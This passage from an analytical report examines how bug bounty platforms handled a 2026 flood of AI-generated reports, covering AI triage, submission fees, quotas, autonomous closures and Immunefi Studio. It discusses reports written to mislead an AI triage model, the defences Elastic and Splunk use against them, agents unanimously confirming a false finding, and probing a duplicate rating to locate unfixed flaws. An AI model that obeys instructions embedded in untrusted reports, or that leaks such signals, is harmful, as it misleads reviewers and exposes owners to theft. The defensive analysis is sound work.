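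If a researcher and a platform use similar models, the platform's model may repeat the researcher's mistake. A HackerOne opinion piece in Infosecurity Magazine warns that a model checking its own work tends to confirm it and calls for "a different model, a different method or a different mind".

Opus 4.6 produced 93 findings across three live smart contract contests, and none was valid, according to *Five AI Agents Unanimously Confirmed a Security Vulnerability* (2026) by the security company Cecuro. The top-ranked finding was a claim that a protocol's record of its debts would grow too large over time. Five agents running the same model all confirmed it. The claim was wrong because an outdated figure was just catching up with the correct one.

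Cecuro sells a competing audit service, so it benefits from making general-purpose AI look bad. Cecuro also reports that the model reversed its conclusion as soon as someone gave it an arithmetic counterargument. That could mean the model was capable of spotting the error, but a model that reverses so quickly might also retract a correct finding.

Shared mistakes of this kind lead mainly to false acceptances. If a model has found a real flaw, a similar model will probably recognise it in a report. False rejections are more likely when a person finds something that current models don't understand. Those reports are especially valuable because the program is unlikely to get the same finding from anyone's AI. The false rejection rate could be low on average but much higher for the most original reports. A good test would include a separate group of flaws that models had failed to find on their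 own.

One option is to use a different model for sorting. *Build your own vulnerability harness* (2026) describes how Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, scans its own code with one model to find flaws and another to judge them. This helps only if the models make different mistakes. If three models are each wrong 10% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote is wrong only 2.8% of the time. But Prins and colleagues found that 75% of the errors were shared by at least two of their three models, and majority voting barely helped. The three models came from two companies, so even switching supplier gives limited protection.

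Checking a finding with a different method is stronger than asking a second model. Cloudflare uses ordinary software to check that the files named in a finding exist, and requires a working test on unmodified code. Similarly, a simple program can check on a copy of a blockchain whether the attacker ended up with more money, regardless of either model's output.

Cloudflare doesn't claim a rate of missed flaws, because nobody has a complete list of the bugs in its code. A bug bounty platform can more easily measure how many valid reports its triage misses, because it has every report it rejected and can have people recheck them.

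### Reports come from strangers

Some senders may write a report to influence the system's verdict. Elastic considers this the most likely attack on its system and says it spent as much time on security as on triage.

Elastic's main safeguard is to limit what the model can do. The model writes its analysis to storage, and separate software posts it as an internal comment for an engineer. The model can't message researchers, open tickets for developers or use Elastic's HackerOne credentials. The researcher's steps run without internet access, on a separate machine from the one that analysed the report. Elastic also keeps the triage rules fixed between software updates, so a series of misleading reports can't gradually change them.

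Splunk treats everything in a report as evidence to check, never as an instruction, so a report can't change the order of work, relax the requirements for proof or authorise an action. The tool compares each claim with the code, documentation and settings, which also helps catch exaggeration by well-meaning reporters.

These measures do more to limit the damage from a wrong verdict than to prevent one. If a report misleads the model, only the second review and the engineer are left to catch the error, and the same report could mislead the second review too. Elastic therefore says it isn't comfortable with AI closing reports on its own. HackerOne, however, began letting AI close clear-cut spam and duplicates in the third quarter, according to Ng. Without an engineer, a platform needs another check that doesn't depend on the model's reading of the report, such as running the proof of concept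 or having analysts audit a random sample of closures.

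## July to October 2026: identity checks, submission fees and quotas

Checking the AI's verdicts takes people's time, so between July and October several programs also tried to reduce the number of bad reports they received. They asked researchers to prove who they were, charged them for each report, or limited how many they could send. These measures apply before anyone has read the report, so they can't separate good reports from bad ones and help only if they discourage careless researchers more than careful ones.

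### HackerOne's identity check

In the third quarter, HackerOne began requiring researchers to verify their identity before submitting to a bounty program. According to Lee, HackerOne had already updated its code of conduct to make researchers responsible for the quality of their reports, whether a person or a tool wrote the first draft. An identity check makes it much harder for a banned researcher to return under a new account, so bans, reputation scores and limits per person should work better. But it adds no cost per report, and one verified person can still send hundreds of reports.

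Many crypto programs already checked identities before paying. For example, Immunefi's *Frankendancer* (2024), the terms for a program covering Solana blockchain software, requires a name, date of birth, proof of address and a copy of an official identity document. HackerOne began asking for identification before submission. This mainly affects people who want to warn an owner without giving a name, since researchers who expect to collect a reward would have to identify themselves eventually.

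HackerOne still lets anyone submit to its vulnerability disclosure programs, which accept reports without promising payment. The Ethereum Foundation also keeps its bounty program open to anonymous researchers. According to its rules page, *bug bounty*, they can't collect a reward but can have it donated to charity without proving who they are.

In October, HackerOne also gave customers more control over submission thresholds and the volume of reports to public programs. Lee says the ratio of useful to useless reports is improving, but gives no figure and doesn't separate the effects of the measures. The identity check didn't end the surge, since October's volume was just below September's peak. Volume might have grown even faster without the check, but HackerOne's figures can't show whether it would have.

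### Firedancer's 1 SOL rule

Jump Crypto develops Firedancer, software that validators use to check transactions on the Solana network. Validators with about 15% of all staked SOL, Solana's token, run it, according to BTC-ECHO's *Solana von KI-Meldungen überrollt*. A flaw in Firedancer could interrupt transactions or leave computers on the network with different records of account balances.

Jump Crypto held a contest for Firedancer from April 9 to May 9, with $1 million in prizes. The 162 participants sent 809 reports, which contained 127 distinct findings. Nearly half of the valid reports were duplicates, so there were probably around 250 valid reports and 560 invalid ones. At one point, 299 reports were waiting for review. *AI垃圾訊息攪局 Jump Crypto對Firedancer漏洞報告開徵1 SOL提報費* (吳, 2026) reports that the bad reports took up so much of the engineers' time that they delayed fixes for important flaws.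 Ishan Bhatt, a researcher at Jump Crypto, said that AI had made bugs easy to find but that assessing them still took a lot of work.

In October, Jump Crypto began requiring researchers to destroy 1 SOL, then worth about $100, for each report they wanted considered for a bounty. They don't get it back, even if the flaw is real but someone else reported it first. 吳 writes that the fee applies to every report, while Ng and BTC-ECHO say it applies only to those seeking a bounty. If Ng and BTC-ECHO are right, someone who finds a flaw by accident can still warn the team for free.

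Jump Crypto receives nothing when the token is destroyed, or burned, so it can't make money by attracting reports and rejecting them, as it could with an ordinary fee. But the fee also doesn't help pay its reviewers.

The new submission system also limits reports to 3,000 characters, or roughly 500 English words. This should make bad reports quicker to read. Google made a similar request in April, asking for short reports with a way to reproduce the flaw and only the files needed to check it, according to IT Brew's *Is AI decimating the bug bounty industry?*

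At the same time, Jump Crypto doubled the standard rewards to between $2,000 and $200,000, depending on severity, until November 20. It tripled them, to as much as $300,000, for flaws in Alpenglow, the new method Solana's computers use to agree on transactions. Alpenglow went live on October 21, according to The Block's *Anza's Alpenglow goes live on Solana, cutting finality to 150 milliseconds* (2026).

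The bonus looks less generous next to the same team's Frankendancer program, which in June offered rewards of $5,000 to $500,000, with no mention of a fee. The two programs may cover different code, so the team hasn't necessarily cut its rewards.

### Other programs that charge

The Ethereum Foundation used a burn before Jump Crypto did. By May, its submission form required researchers to destroy some ether before they could send a report, with no refunds. The Foundation describes the amount as small. It also discards reports without a clear proof of concept and doesn't reply to them.

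The Ethereum Foundation publishes instructions for AI agents that help researchers with their reports. For most flaws, the instructions require an attack that works on a small local copy of the network or a reproducible test of how a transaction changes the blockchain. A test of one isolated function isn't enough, because the rest of the system might block the attack. An agent that follows these instructions could discard many bad reports before its user pays to submit them.

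Immunefi says "pay-to-submit pricing" keeps spam away from customers of its managed triage service. Its product page doesn't include the price, refund terms, or any figures to support the claim. Immunefi also sells an add-on that restricts a program to a selected group of experienced researchers. This should cut bad reports considerably, but the customer loses access to most of the 83,000 registered researchers whom Immunefi advertises as a reason to join.

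### When a report is worth sending

A researcher who cares only about money should send a report if:

chance of payment × reward > fee + cost of the work

Suppose a careless sender has a 2% chance of earning Firedancer's lowest doubled reward of $2,000. 1inch paid for about 2% of reports in its Aqua program. Each report would then earn $40 on average. If a report costs $1 to produce, the sender can expect to make $39 on it without a fee and lose $61 with a $100 fee.

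Suppose a careful researcher does $300 worth of work on a report that has a 40% chance of earning the bounty. The report is worth $800 on average, so the fee cuts the expected profit from $500 to $400. The careful researcher loses a fifth of the profit, but sending careless reports is no longer profitable at all.

The 1 SOL fee also seems reasonable compared with the cost of review. Turso, a database company that closed its bounty program in May, complained that a bad report takes perhaps a minute to generate and hours to handle, according to IT Brew. Elastic's time estimate is shorter. If an engineer's time costs $100 an hour, it implies a cost of $50 to $100 per report, which is similar to the fee.

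The $100 fee is a much weaker deterrent when the possible reward is large. If the reward is $200,000, a 2% chance of winning it is worth $4,000, and even a one in 1,000 chance is worth $200, twice the fee. Careless senders rarely find critical flaws, so their real chance is probably much lower, but they may not know this. The models that Feng and colleagues tested usually overestimated severity, and someone whose chatbot rates a flaw as critical might pay the $100. The fee would then discourage them only after several rejections.

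The fee also might not have stopped most of the reports in the spring contest. About 16% of those reports led to a distinct finding. If a sender had that chance of earning $2,000, the expected payout would be about $314 per report, more than three times the fee. A contest on new code probably offers better odds than a permanent program, but the assumed 2% success rate is still much lower than the rate in Firedancer's own results.

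The fee's dollar value changes with the price of SOL, while the rewards are set in dollars. CoinLab's *Bug bounty platforms use AI to triage a flood of AI-made reports* (2026) showed SOL at $71.44 in late November. At that price, a sender would have needed about a 7% chance of earning the standard minimum reward of $1,000 to cover the fee, compared with 5% under the October bonus and SOL price.

### Duplicates hurt careful researchers more than the fee does

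The careful researcher's 40% chance of payment applies only if nobody else has reported the flaw. If half of valid reports are duplicates, as in the spring contest, that chance falls to 20% and the average payout per report falls from $800 to $400, a loss four times the size of the $100 fee. After the fee and $300 of work, the researcher only breaks even.

The researcher could recover the fee if it discourages enough rivals from submitting. To recover $100, the researcher needs the chance of payment to rise from 20% to 25%, which would require the share of duplicates among valid reports to fall from 50% to about 38%.

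The fee may not deter many duplicates of valid reports, because the people who send them have found real flaws. Suppose several people find the same flaw at about the same time and each is equally likely to report it first. With a $2,000 reward and a $100 fee, they would still gain on average by reporting it if there were fewer than 20 of them. With a $200,000 reward, the limit is 2,000. The fee is therefore much better at reducing invalid reports than duplicates.

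Warning researchers about duplicates before they pay would help more. Ng reports that Immunefi introduced a tool in November that can do this. The tool must limit what it reveals, because a thief who learns that a flaw is a duplicate also learns that it is probably real and may not yet be fixed.

Even with a perfect warning, researchers can't recover the time they have already spent. Once they have a finished report, they only have to decide whether to risk another $100, but when choosing a program they have to consider the whole $400 cost. High fees and frequent duplicates may therefore lead skilled researchers to look at different code, and the program's operators would never know.

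### Whom each measure discourages

The table gives the likely effect of each measure used alone.

| Measure | Mass submitters | Newcomers | Poor researchers | People who need anonymity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Destroyed fee | Strong, unless they expect large rewards | Moderate, since they are less sure of their findings | Strong | Weak |
| Refundable deposit | Strong if most of their reports are invalid | Moderate | Moderate, since they still need the money up front | Weak |
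| Reputation threshold | Strong until they earn enough points | Strong | Weak | Weak if they can keep a pseudonym |
| Identity check | Weak, except against extra accounts | Weak | Weak if they have the right documents | Strong |
| Quota | Strong if they can't open extra accounts | Weak | Weak | Weak |

A refundable deposit is usually fairer than a destroyed fee. If a program returned the $100 for every valid report, including duplicates, the careful researcher would lose an average of $60 per report and the careless sender $98. If it returned the deposit only for reports that earned a bounty, the careful researcher would lose $80, because half of that researcher's valid reports would be duplicates.

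Refunds also mean that a researcher whose report is wrongly rejected loses the deposit, and a program that keeps those deposits would profit from rejections. It could avoid this conflict of interest by burning the deposits it doesn't return. Requiring evidence for rejections would also help. The Frankendancer terms, for instance, require the team to prove it already knew about a flaw before dismissing a report as a duplicate.

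Average profits don't show the risk to poor researchers. The contest's participants sent about five reports each, which would cost $500 under the October rule. A researcher with a 20% chance of earning a reward on each report has about a one-in-three chance of earning nothing from five. A wealthy researcher can lose $500 and continue, but that is a large sum in many countries.

Readers of Hackaday's *The CURL Project Drops Bug Bounties Due To AI Slop* (2026) discussed some of these trade-offs in January. One suggested charging a refundable fee for an account's first few reports and making submissions free after a successful one. This would cost established researchers nothing but make new accounts expensive for spammers. Another objected that a small fee means little next to a large bounty, while a large fee would stop people who find bugs by accident from reporting them. Letting people report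 for free if they forgo a reward would solve the latter problem.

An owner can also discourage weak reports by paying less for minor flaws. In May, GitHub said it would reward low-risk findings with merchandise instead of money, according to IT Brew. GitHub applied a new reward structure to reports from July 27 onward and kept the old terms for earlier ones (GitHub, 2026). Smaller rewards don't require researchers to risk their own money, but they reduce the incentive to look for minor flaws. Most of the flaws that 1inch paid for in Aqua were minor.

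### Apple's quota and Bynario

Quotas have already delayed reports of real flaws. After a flood of AI-generated claims, Apple limited how many reports a researcher could have open at once. Researchers who reached the limit had to wait 30 days before sending more. Sims, citing the Financial Times, says the seven-person security team Bynario reached the limit.

Bynario reported eight exploits to Apple in 2025. In 2026, it used ChatGPT to find more than 50 in three weeks. Apple's system initially blocked it from reporting five of them. One of the exploits used a flaw in old macOS Screen Sharing code for connecting with a separate password. Someone who logged in this way could read protected files and eventually run commands with full control of the computer. The exploit was worth up to $200,000 on the black market.

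Apple told the Financial Times that it had since contacted Bynario, and that researchers could request a higher quota through its security portal at any time. That is a sensible exception, and Bynario might have avoided the problem by asking earlier. But the default limit capped the number of reports regardless of quality, so it restricted a team with dozens of findings much as it would a spammer.

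This is only one case, and Sims doesn't say how long the delay lasted or whether anyone used the flaw in the meantime. It is still good evidence that a quota can stop valuable reports, since Apple didn't dispute that its limit had affected Bynario. A quota that rises automatically with each valid report would work better for productive researchers. Newcomers with several serious findings would still need a quick exception, especially in crypto, where a thief with a similar model could find the same flaw during a 30-day wait.

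### Nobody has published a before-and-after comparison

Jump Crypto, the Ethereum Foundation and Immunefi haven't published the number of reports they received before and after they introduced a fee. The closest evidence is the Ethereum Foundation's form, which still warned in May that reports had increased greatly and that replies could take several days. So a small burn didn't immediately solve the problem, though there might have been many more reports without it.

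Firedancer's results would be hard to interpret even if Jump Crypto published them, because Jump Crypto introduced the fee, the length limit and the larger rewards together, just after Alpenglow went live. The fee should reduce the number of reports, while the larger rewards and new code should increase it. Report numbers also ordinarily vary a lot. HackenProof's monthly total fell by nearly half between May and August, so a program that started charging in June could easily have mistaken a decline that was happening anyway for an effect of its fee.

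A platform could run a much better test by introducing the same fee in some programs but not in similar ones, then comparing the number of valid reports, critical flaws and first-time researchers. It would also need to know what the fee had kept out. For example, it could let people who decline to pay submit their reports for free, without a bounty, and have analysts check a random sample of those reports for real flaws.

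## October and November 2026: verdicts without human review, and the results so far

While some programs were starting to charge for reports, platforms were letting AI decide more of them without human review. HackenProof announced in October that AI was triaging 70% of submissions "fully autonomously" and that the company aimed to reach 85% by the end of 2026, according to Ng. In November, Lee said that the share at HackerOne was close to 50% and that the company's agents decided only clear-cut cases. Neither company has published an error rate for these verdicts.

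### What "fully autonomously" covers at HackenProof

Taken literally, the phrase means that the AI's verdict takes effect without a person reviewing it first. That is hard to reconcile with hybrid triage, which HackenProof recommended for most programs in September, promising that "No decision ships without review". HackenProof's service page and documentation don't define the phrase or break down the 70% by service level or type of verdict.

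Both statements could be true, because HackenProof suggests its AI level for busy programs. Most programs could be hybrid while a few at the AI level receive most of the reports. But if analysts confirm every decision at the manual and hybrid levels, programs at the AI level must receive at least 70% of all reports. If people still decide one in ten reports at the AI level, those programs must receive about 78%. The 85% target would then require HackenProof to move even more of its reports away from the level it recommends.

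Another possibility is that HackenProof's hBrain also closes obvious spam in hybrid programs, and that the promise of review covers only the remaining reports. Or HackenProof may be counting reports that hBrain assesses completely before an analyst approves the result. This second reading best fits its description of managed triage, in which a triager screens each report alongside hBrain and analysts reproduce the flaw. In that case, "fully autonomously" would be an exaggeration. Customers have reason to ask HackenProof which reading is correct, because the risk of a false rejection depends heavily on the answer.

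It also matters whether the AI only rejects reports or accepts them as well. If 60–80% of reports are invalid, as HackerOne estimates, the 70% could all be rejections, with every promising report going to a person. But 85% looks too high for that, because hBrain would have to decide some valid reports too. HackenProof's reports may be worse than HackerOne's, though. 1inch paid for only 3% of the reports to its HackenProof programs in the first half of the year, although some of the unpaid ones described real flaws.

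### How many reports are left for people

The table applies HackenProof's percentages to its average volume in the third quarter. It assumes that people made nearly all the decisions in December 2025.

| Situation | Reports a month | Decided by AI | Left for people | Wrong AI verdicts at a 1% error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | about 2,500 | few | about 2,500 | not applicable |
| 70% autonomous | 6,100 | 4,270 | 1,830 | 43 |
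| 85% autonomous | 6,100 | 5,185 | 915 | 52 |

If 70% of reports received verdicts without human review, HackenProof's analysts would have about a quarter fewer reports to review than in December, even though the platform receives 2.4 times as many. Raising the share to 85% would halve that number. HackenProof could then receive 12,200 reports a month before its analysts had as many to review as in December (1,830).

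The analysts' hours may not fall as much, because the AI presumably takes the easy reports. At half an hour each, December's reports would have taken about 1,250 hours. If the 1,830 harder reports left to analysts take an hour each, they would take 1,830 hours. The analysts' work would then still have grown, though more slowly than if the AI had not taken 70% of the reports.

The figure of 43 wrong verdicts assumes a 1% error rate, but hBrain's real rate could be higher or lower. Some errors would be harmless, such as labelling a worthless report "Not Applicable" instead of "Spam". But if 2% of the reports hBrain rules on, or about 85 a month, describe real flaws, it could reject half of those and still be right 99% of the time.

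Immunefi classes about 14.9% of its confirmed reports as critical. If all 43 errors were false rejections and HackenProof's valid reports had the same mix, HackenProof would wrongly close about six reports of critical flaws a month. That is close to the worst case for a 1% error rate, since a well-designed system would have a person review any report that looked critical. Analysts make mistakes too, so the relevant comparison is with how many of the same reports they would have wrongly closed.

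### What HackerOne's agents close

HackerOne's share is lower but probably covers far more reports. It was receiving more than 4,000 reports a week before the surge, and 130% growth would raise that to about 9,200 a week, or 40,000 a month. Half of those would be 20,000 verdicts, so a 1% error rate would mean about 200 mistakes a month.

The agents close reports that are spam, duplicates, merely informative, or not applicable. According to Lee, HackerOne phased in automatic closure by cohort, and only after the agents proved more accurate than its baseline. If a researcher comments on an automatically closed report, a person reviews it. The program can also reopen any closed report.

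These precautions are sensible, but the four categories aren't equally clear-cut. A report with no technical content is easy to recognise as spam, but calling one "informative" requires judging that the behaviour needs no fix. The invented Harbor report, which described a new way around an existing lock, could look like a clear-cut duplicate to an agent that compared only symptoms.

Lee says the agents match or beat human analysts on these simpler verdicts. HackerOne hasn't published either side's accuracy, the number of reports it compared, or how it determined the right answers. The agents couldn't have beaten the analysts if HackerOne had treated the analysts' original verdicts as correct, so it must have used another standard, perhaps a second review. The reliability of the comparison depends largely on the quality of that standard.

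Singh and Prins (2026) write in *Responsible AI at HackerOne* that the company logs its agents' decisions and keeps full audit trails. HackerOne should therefore be able to count how many automatic closures researchers contest and how many a person then reverses. The engineer at Splunk already tracks such reversals, and limits the tool to three tickets per session to avoid mixing evidence between tickets.

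By default, HackerOne's agents need human approval for sensitive actions. Singh and Prins give paying a bounty and changing a program's scope as examples, but not closing a report. An agent can therefore close a report without payment on its own, but a person has to approve paying the researcher. This protects the customer's money well but does less for the researcher, or for the customer if the closed report describes a real flaw.

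HackerOne also still advertises that its triage service reviews and reproduces every report. That description no longer fits about half of the reports. An agent's reading may count as a review, but spam usually contains nothing to reproduce.

Even customers who distrust automatic closure may depend on it. Elastic received more than 1,390 reports in the first half of 2026. Its own engineers make the final decision, but only on reports that get past HackerOne's AI. HackerOne hasn't said which customers were in its cohorts.

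### How researchers can contest a closure

HackerOne's comment rule is the best protection available, because it guarantees a human review and takes the researcher little effort. But it works only if the researcher notices the mistake and cares enough to object. Researchers with good evidence and some experience will probably object. A newcomer may assume that the platform is right, and someone who has moved on to another program may never reply.

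The rule could also create a lot of work for human reviewers. If researchers contested 10% of 20,000 automatic closures a month, people would have to review 2,000 more reports. Spammers could easily contest closures too, because an AI agent that can write a report can also write an objection to its closure. HackerOne may eventually have to restrict the right to a review, for example to people who have already submitted some valid reports, which would exclude many newcomers.

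HackerOne already restricts formal mediation to researchers whose Signal score is above zero, according to its *Navigating Hacker Mediations*. Reports that closed more than three months ago are also ineligible, according to *Hacker Mediation*. If an agent wrongly closes a newcomer's first report, the newcomer would probably not qualify for mediation, so the comment may be their only remedy.

HackenProof has published no equivalent rule for AI verdicts. Its *Submit a report* page explains that researchers can follow status changes and read comments on the report's page, but it doesn't describe an appeal. HackenProof offers general support by email and on Discord, and its triage service includes mediating disputes. A researcher can therefore ask for a second review, but HackenProof doesn't promise that a person will do it or set a deadline for it.

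HackenProof's *Policy on Re-Evaluation of Closed Reports* rules out reconsidering the bounty for an "Informative" report more than three months after it was closed, particularly if the customer has accepted the risk and doesn't plan a fix. This stops disputes over old reports from continuing indefinitely, but a researcher who returns after four months with proof that the flaw was serious may get nothing, even if the original verdict came from hBrain.

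In programs that charge for submissions, a researcher whose report is wrongly rejected also loses the fee, though HackenProof says it may review unusual cases and compensate researchers.

Other platforms offer more recourse. Immunefi replies to requests for help with a dispute within 72 hours, excluding weekends, according to Immunefi's *Mediation*. Intigriti, another general platform, may compensate researchers whose payout would have been higher without its own human or technical error, but not in disputes about severity. Paying for false rejections gives a platform a financial reason to look for them. However, Intigriti's terms refer to mistakes by members of its triage and mediation teams, so it's unclear whether they would cover an AI's verdict.

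Researchers' views are known mostly through the platforms. Lee says researchers "spoke up when they disagreed with a decision" and that this was one of the biggest reasons accuracy improved. This implies that researchers have been finding mistakes worth correcting, but HackerOne doesn't say how many, or how many involved automatic closures. Some researchers must also have benefited, since those who report real flaws wait less when the queue contains less spam.

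### Immunefi Studio checks drafts before submission

Immunefi's new tool, which Ng dates to November, gives researchers feedback before they submit. A researcher writes a draft in Immunefi Studio and asks for a review. According to Immunefi, the review rates the risk that the report is a duplicate, the clarity of the proof of concept, and the claimed impact and severity, and it suggests specific improvements. The researcher can revise the draft and rerun the review as often as necessary before deciding whether to submit it. Immunefi also advertises a sandbox for testing attacks on real targets.

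This should help careful researchers, who can correct a mistake without risking their reputation and drop a duplicate before spending more time on it.

Studio can discourage a researcher from sending a report, although it can't reject one. If it wrongly matched a new flaw to an old report, the researcher might give up, and the owner would never hear about the flaw. That would have the same effect as a false rejection, but it wouldn't be counted as one. Immunefi could estimate how often this happens by having analysts check a sample of drafts that researchers abandoned after a warning.

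Unlimited reviews could also help people polish bad reports. An AI agent could keep rewriting a draft until its ratings improved, even if the flaw didn't exist. The example on Immunefi's product page shows the verdict "Confirmed" for a draft that still lacks a clear, reproducible test. The example is only an advertisement, but if the real tool does the same, it can mark a report "Confirmed" without anyone having seen the attack work.

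The duplicate rating could also help thieves find unfixed flaws. Suppose a thief has an AI model list 50 suspicious places in a lending protocol's code. One is a real flaw that a researcher reported last week and the developers haven't fixed. The thief writes a draft report for each place and runs all 50 through Studio. If Studio gives the draft about the real flaw a high duplicate risk, the thief knows where to look first and that there may be little time before the fix. The thief might learn more by changing the function or the attack named in the draft and watching how the rating changes.

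A high rating wouldn't prove that the flaw was real, since most reports are invalid and the draft might match one of those. If Immunefi compared drafts only with valid reports, the rating would be more useful to researchers, but also to thieves. Thieves can already test many attacks on a private copy of the blockchain, so Studio would help them most with flaws that are slow or difficult to test.

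Immunefi's example gives a one-word duplicate rating and does not show the matching report, which limits what a user can learn. Immunefi also tracks every run on a draft, so it should have a record to examine after a theft. Its product page describes no other protection against this kind of probing and encourages people to iterate as many times as they need. A safer version would give the rating only after the draft's proof of concept had worked. Someone with a working attack already knows the flaw is real, so they would learn much less from the rating.

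### HackerOne's faster validation

According to Lee, HackerOne validated 92% of new critical reports within 24 hours in October and triaged new reports faster than at any time in the previous 12 months. Lee doesn't give the share for a year earlier, so the size of the improvement is unknown. It's also unclear whether "critical" means the researcher's own rating or the severity after review. If it's the severity after review, the figure would leave out any critical report that an agent wrongly closed.

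Triage throughput, the number of reports that move on from "new" status, was about 2.4 times as high in October as a year earlier. The volume of new reports in the third quarter was 2.3 times as high, so HackerOne was roughly keeping pace. If automatic closures count towards throughput and made up half of it, people moved about 1.2 times as many reports as in the previous October. The agents would then account for most of the growth, and extra analysts could account for the rest.

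But the agents may have had little to do with the speed on critical reports, since they decide alone only those they classify as clear-cut. Between April and June, HackerOne introduced TriageOne Smart Routing, which puts the most critical reports first and sends each one to an analyst with suitable skills. Putting critical reports first would speed them up even if analysts handled no more reports overall. The routing also uses the researcher's record, so critical reports from newcomers could be overrepresented among the 8% that took longer than a day.

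HackerOne could separate these effects with data it already has. It introduced automatic closures to different groups at different times, so it could compare the change in validation times after each group started with the change over the same period in groups still waiting. The comparison would be strongest if HackerOne had chosen the groups at random. If it began with the easiest reports or programs, their faster times might have little to do with the agents.

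Even with faster validation, owners may not fix flaws in time. Sprague, HackerOne's chief executive, writes in TechRadar's *AI floods security teams with findings* that customers cut the time to fix a critical flaw by about half in a year, while their backlog of unresolved critical flaws grew nearly 29-fold. That rise may partly reflect a small starting number, which Sprague doesn't give. HackerOne (2026) reports that the total number of open valid reports rose 131% between 2024 and 2026.

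The average repair time covers only flaws that owners have fixed, so it can fall while the backlog grows. If a team quickly fixes ten simple flaws and leaves ten difficult ones open, its average reflects only the quick repairs. A crypto protocol's users may have money at risk until the repair is live, so a verdict within a day helps only if the developers can act on it.

### Immunefi's October results

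Immunefi's programs confirmed 233 valid reports in October, more than triple the 73 in October 2025, and 46 critical flaws, more than quadruple the 11 a year earlier. Unlike figures for speed or total submissions, these count problems that programs accepted as real, so they are the best evidence that the surge was useful to crypto bounty programs.

However, October 2025 seems to have been a quiet month. Immunefi counted 7,695 confirmed reports in total, including 1,143 critical ones for blockchain code. If these cover the same 62 months as its payout data, the averages are about 124 confirmed reports and 18 critical flaws a month. October 2026 had 1.9 times the average number of valid reports and 2.5 times the average number of critical flaws. This increase is large, but much smaller than the increase over October 2025.

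The share of valid reports that were critical rose from 15.1% to 19.7% in October. At the long-run rate of 14.9%, 233 valid reports would include about 35 critical ones, so October had 11 more than expected. Chance would rarely produce a gap this large if the reports were independent, but a single badly written protocol could contain several critical flaws. One month isn't enough to show that researchers' findings have become more serious.

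Several things other than AI triage could explain the rise in valid reports:

- Stronger models help people find more real flaws, and more people were looking.
- Immunefi took on Code4rena's bounty customers after May, which gave researchers more code to examine. Without the number of active programs in each October, it's impossible to calculate valid reports per program.
- Higher rewards may have drawn researchers towards serious flaws. Sprague told Help Net Security that programs were paying more for critical and novel findings and less for minor ones, and 68% of the researchers HackerOne surveyed said AI had pushed them towards complex bugs with higher bounties.
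- Immunefi may have confirmed reports in October that researchers had sent in earlier months. Clearing a backlog raises the monthly count even if nobody is finding more flaws.

AI triage could have contributed to the last of these by helping analysts clear the backlog, and faster decisions may also attract better researchers. But sorting reports doesn't make them valid, so the main cause probably lies with the researchers. Studio can't be responsible, because Immunefi introduced it in November. Growth was already under way in July, when Immunefi's confirmed and paid reports rose 18% and researchers earned $2.32 million, according to The Block's *Crypto lost $110 million to hacks in July amid rising bug bounty activity* (2026).

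Immunefi's submissions grew 136% in the first nine months of the year. If submissions in October grew at the same rate, the share of Immunefi's reports that were valid rose by about a third. But according to Sprague, submissions to bug bounty platforms have grown 2.8 times since January 2025 and valid reports only 1.9 times, so the valid share fell by about a third. Immunefi's submission fees and stricter proof requirements might explain the difference, but so might the unusually low count in October 2025. Sprague adds that a growing share of reports is still waiting for more information or a decision, so the number of valid reports could still rise.

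Losses from hacks don't settle the question either. Immunefi put July's losses across crypto at roughly $110 million, while the theft from the exchange Binance makes up most of October's total. Any money the 46 critical reports saved would be too small to notice next to that theft, and loss totals don't include attacks that were prevented.
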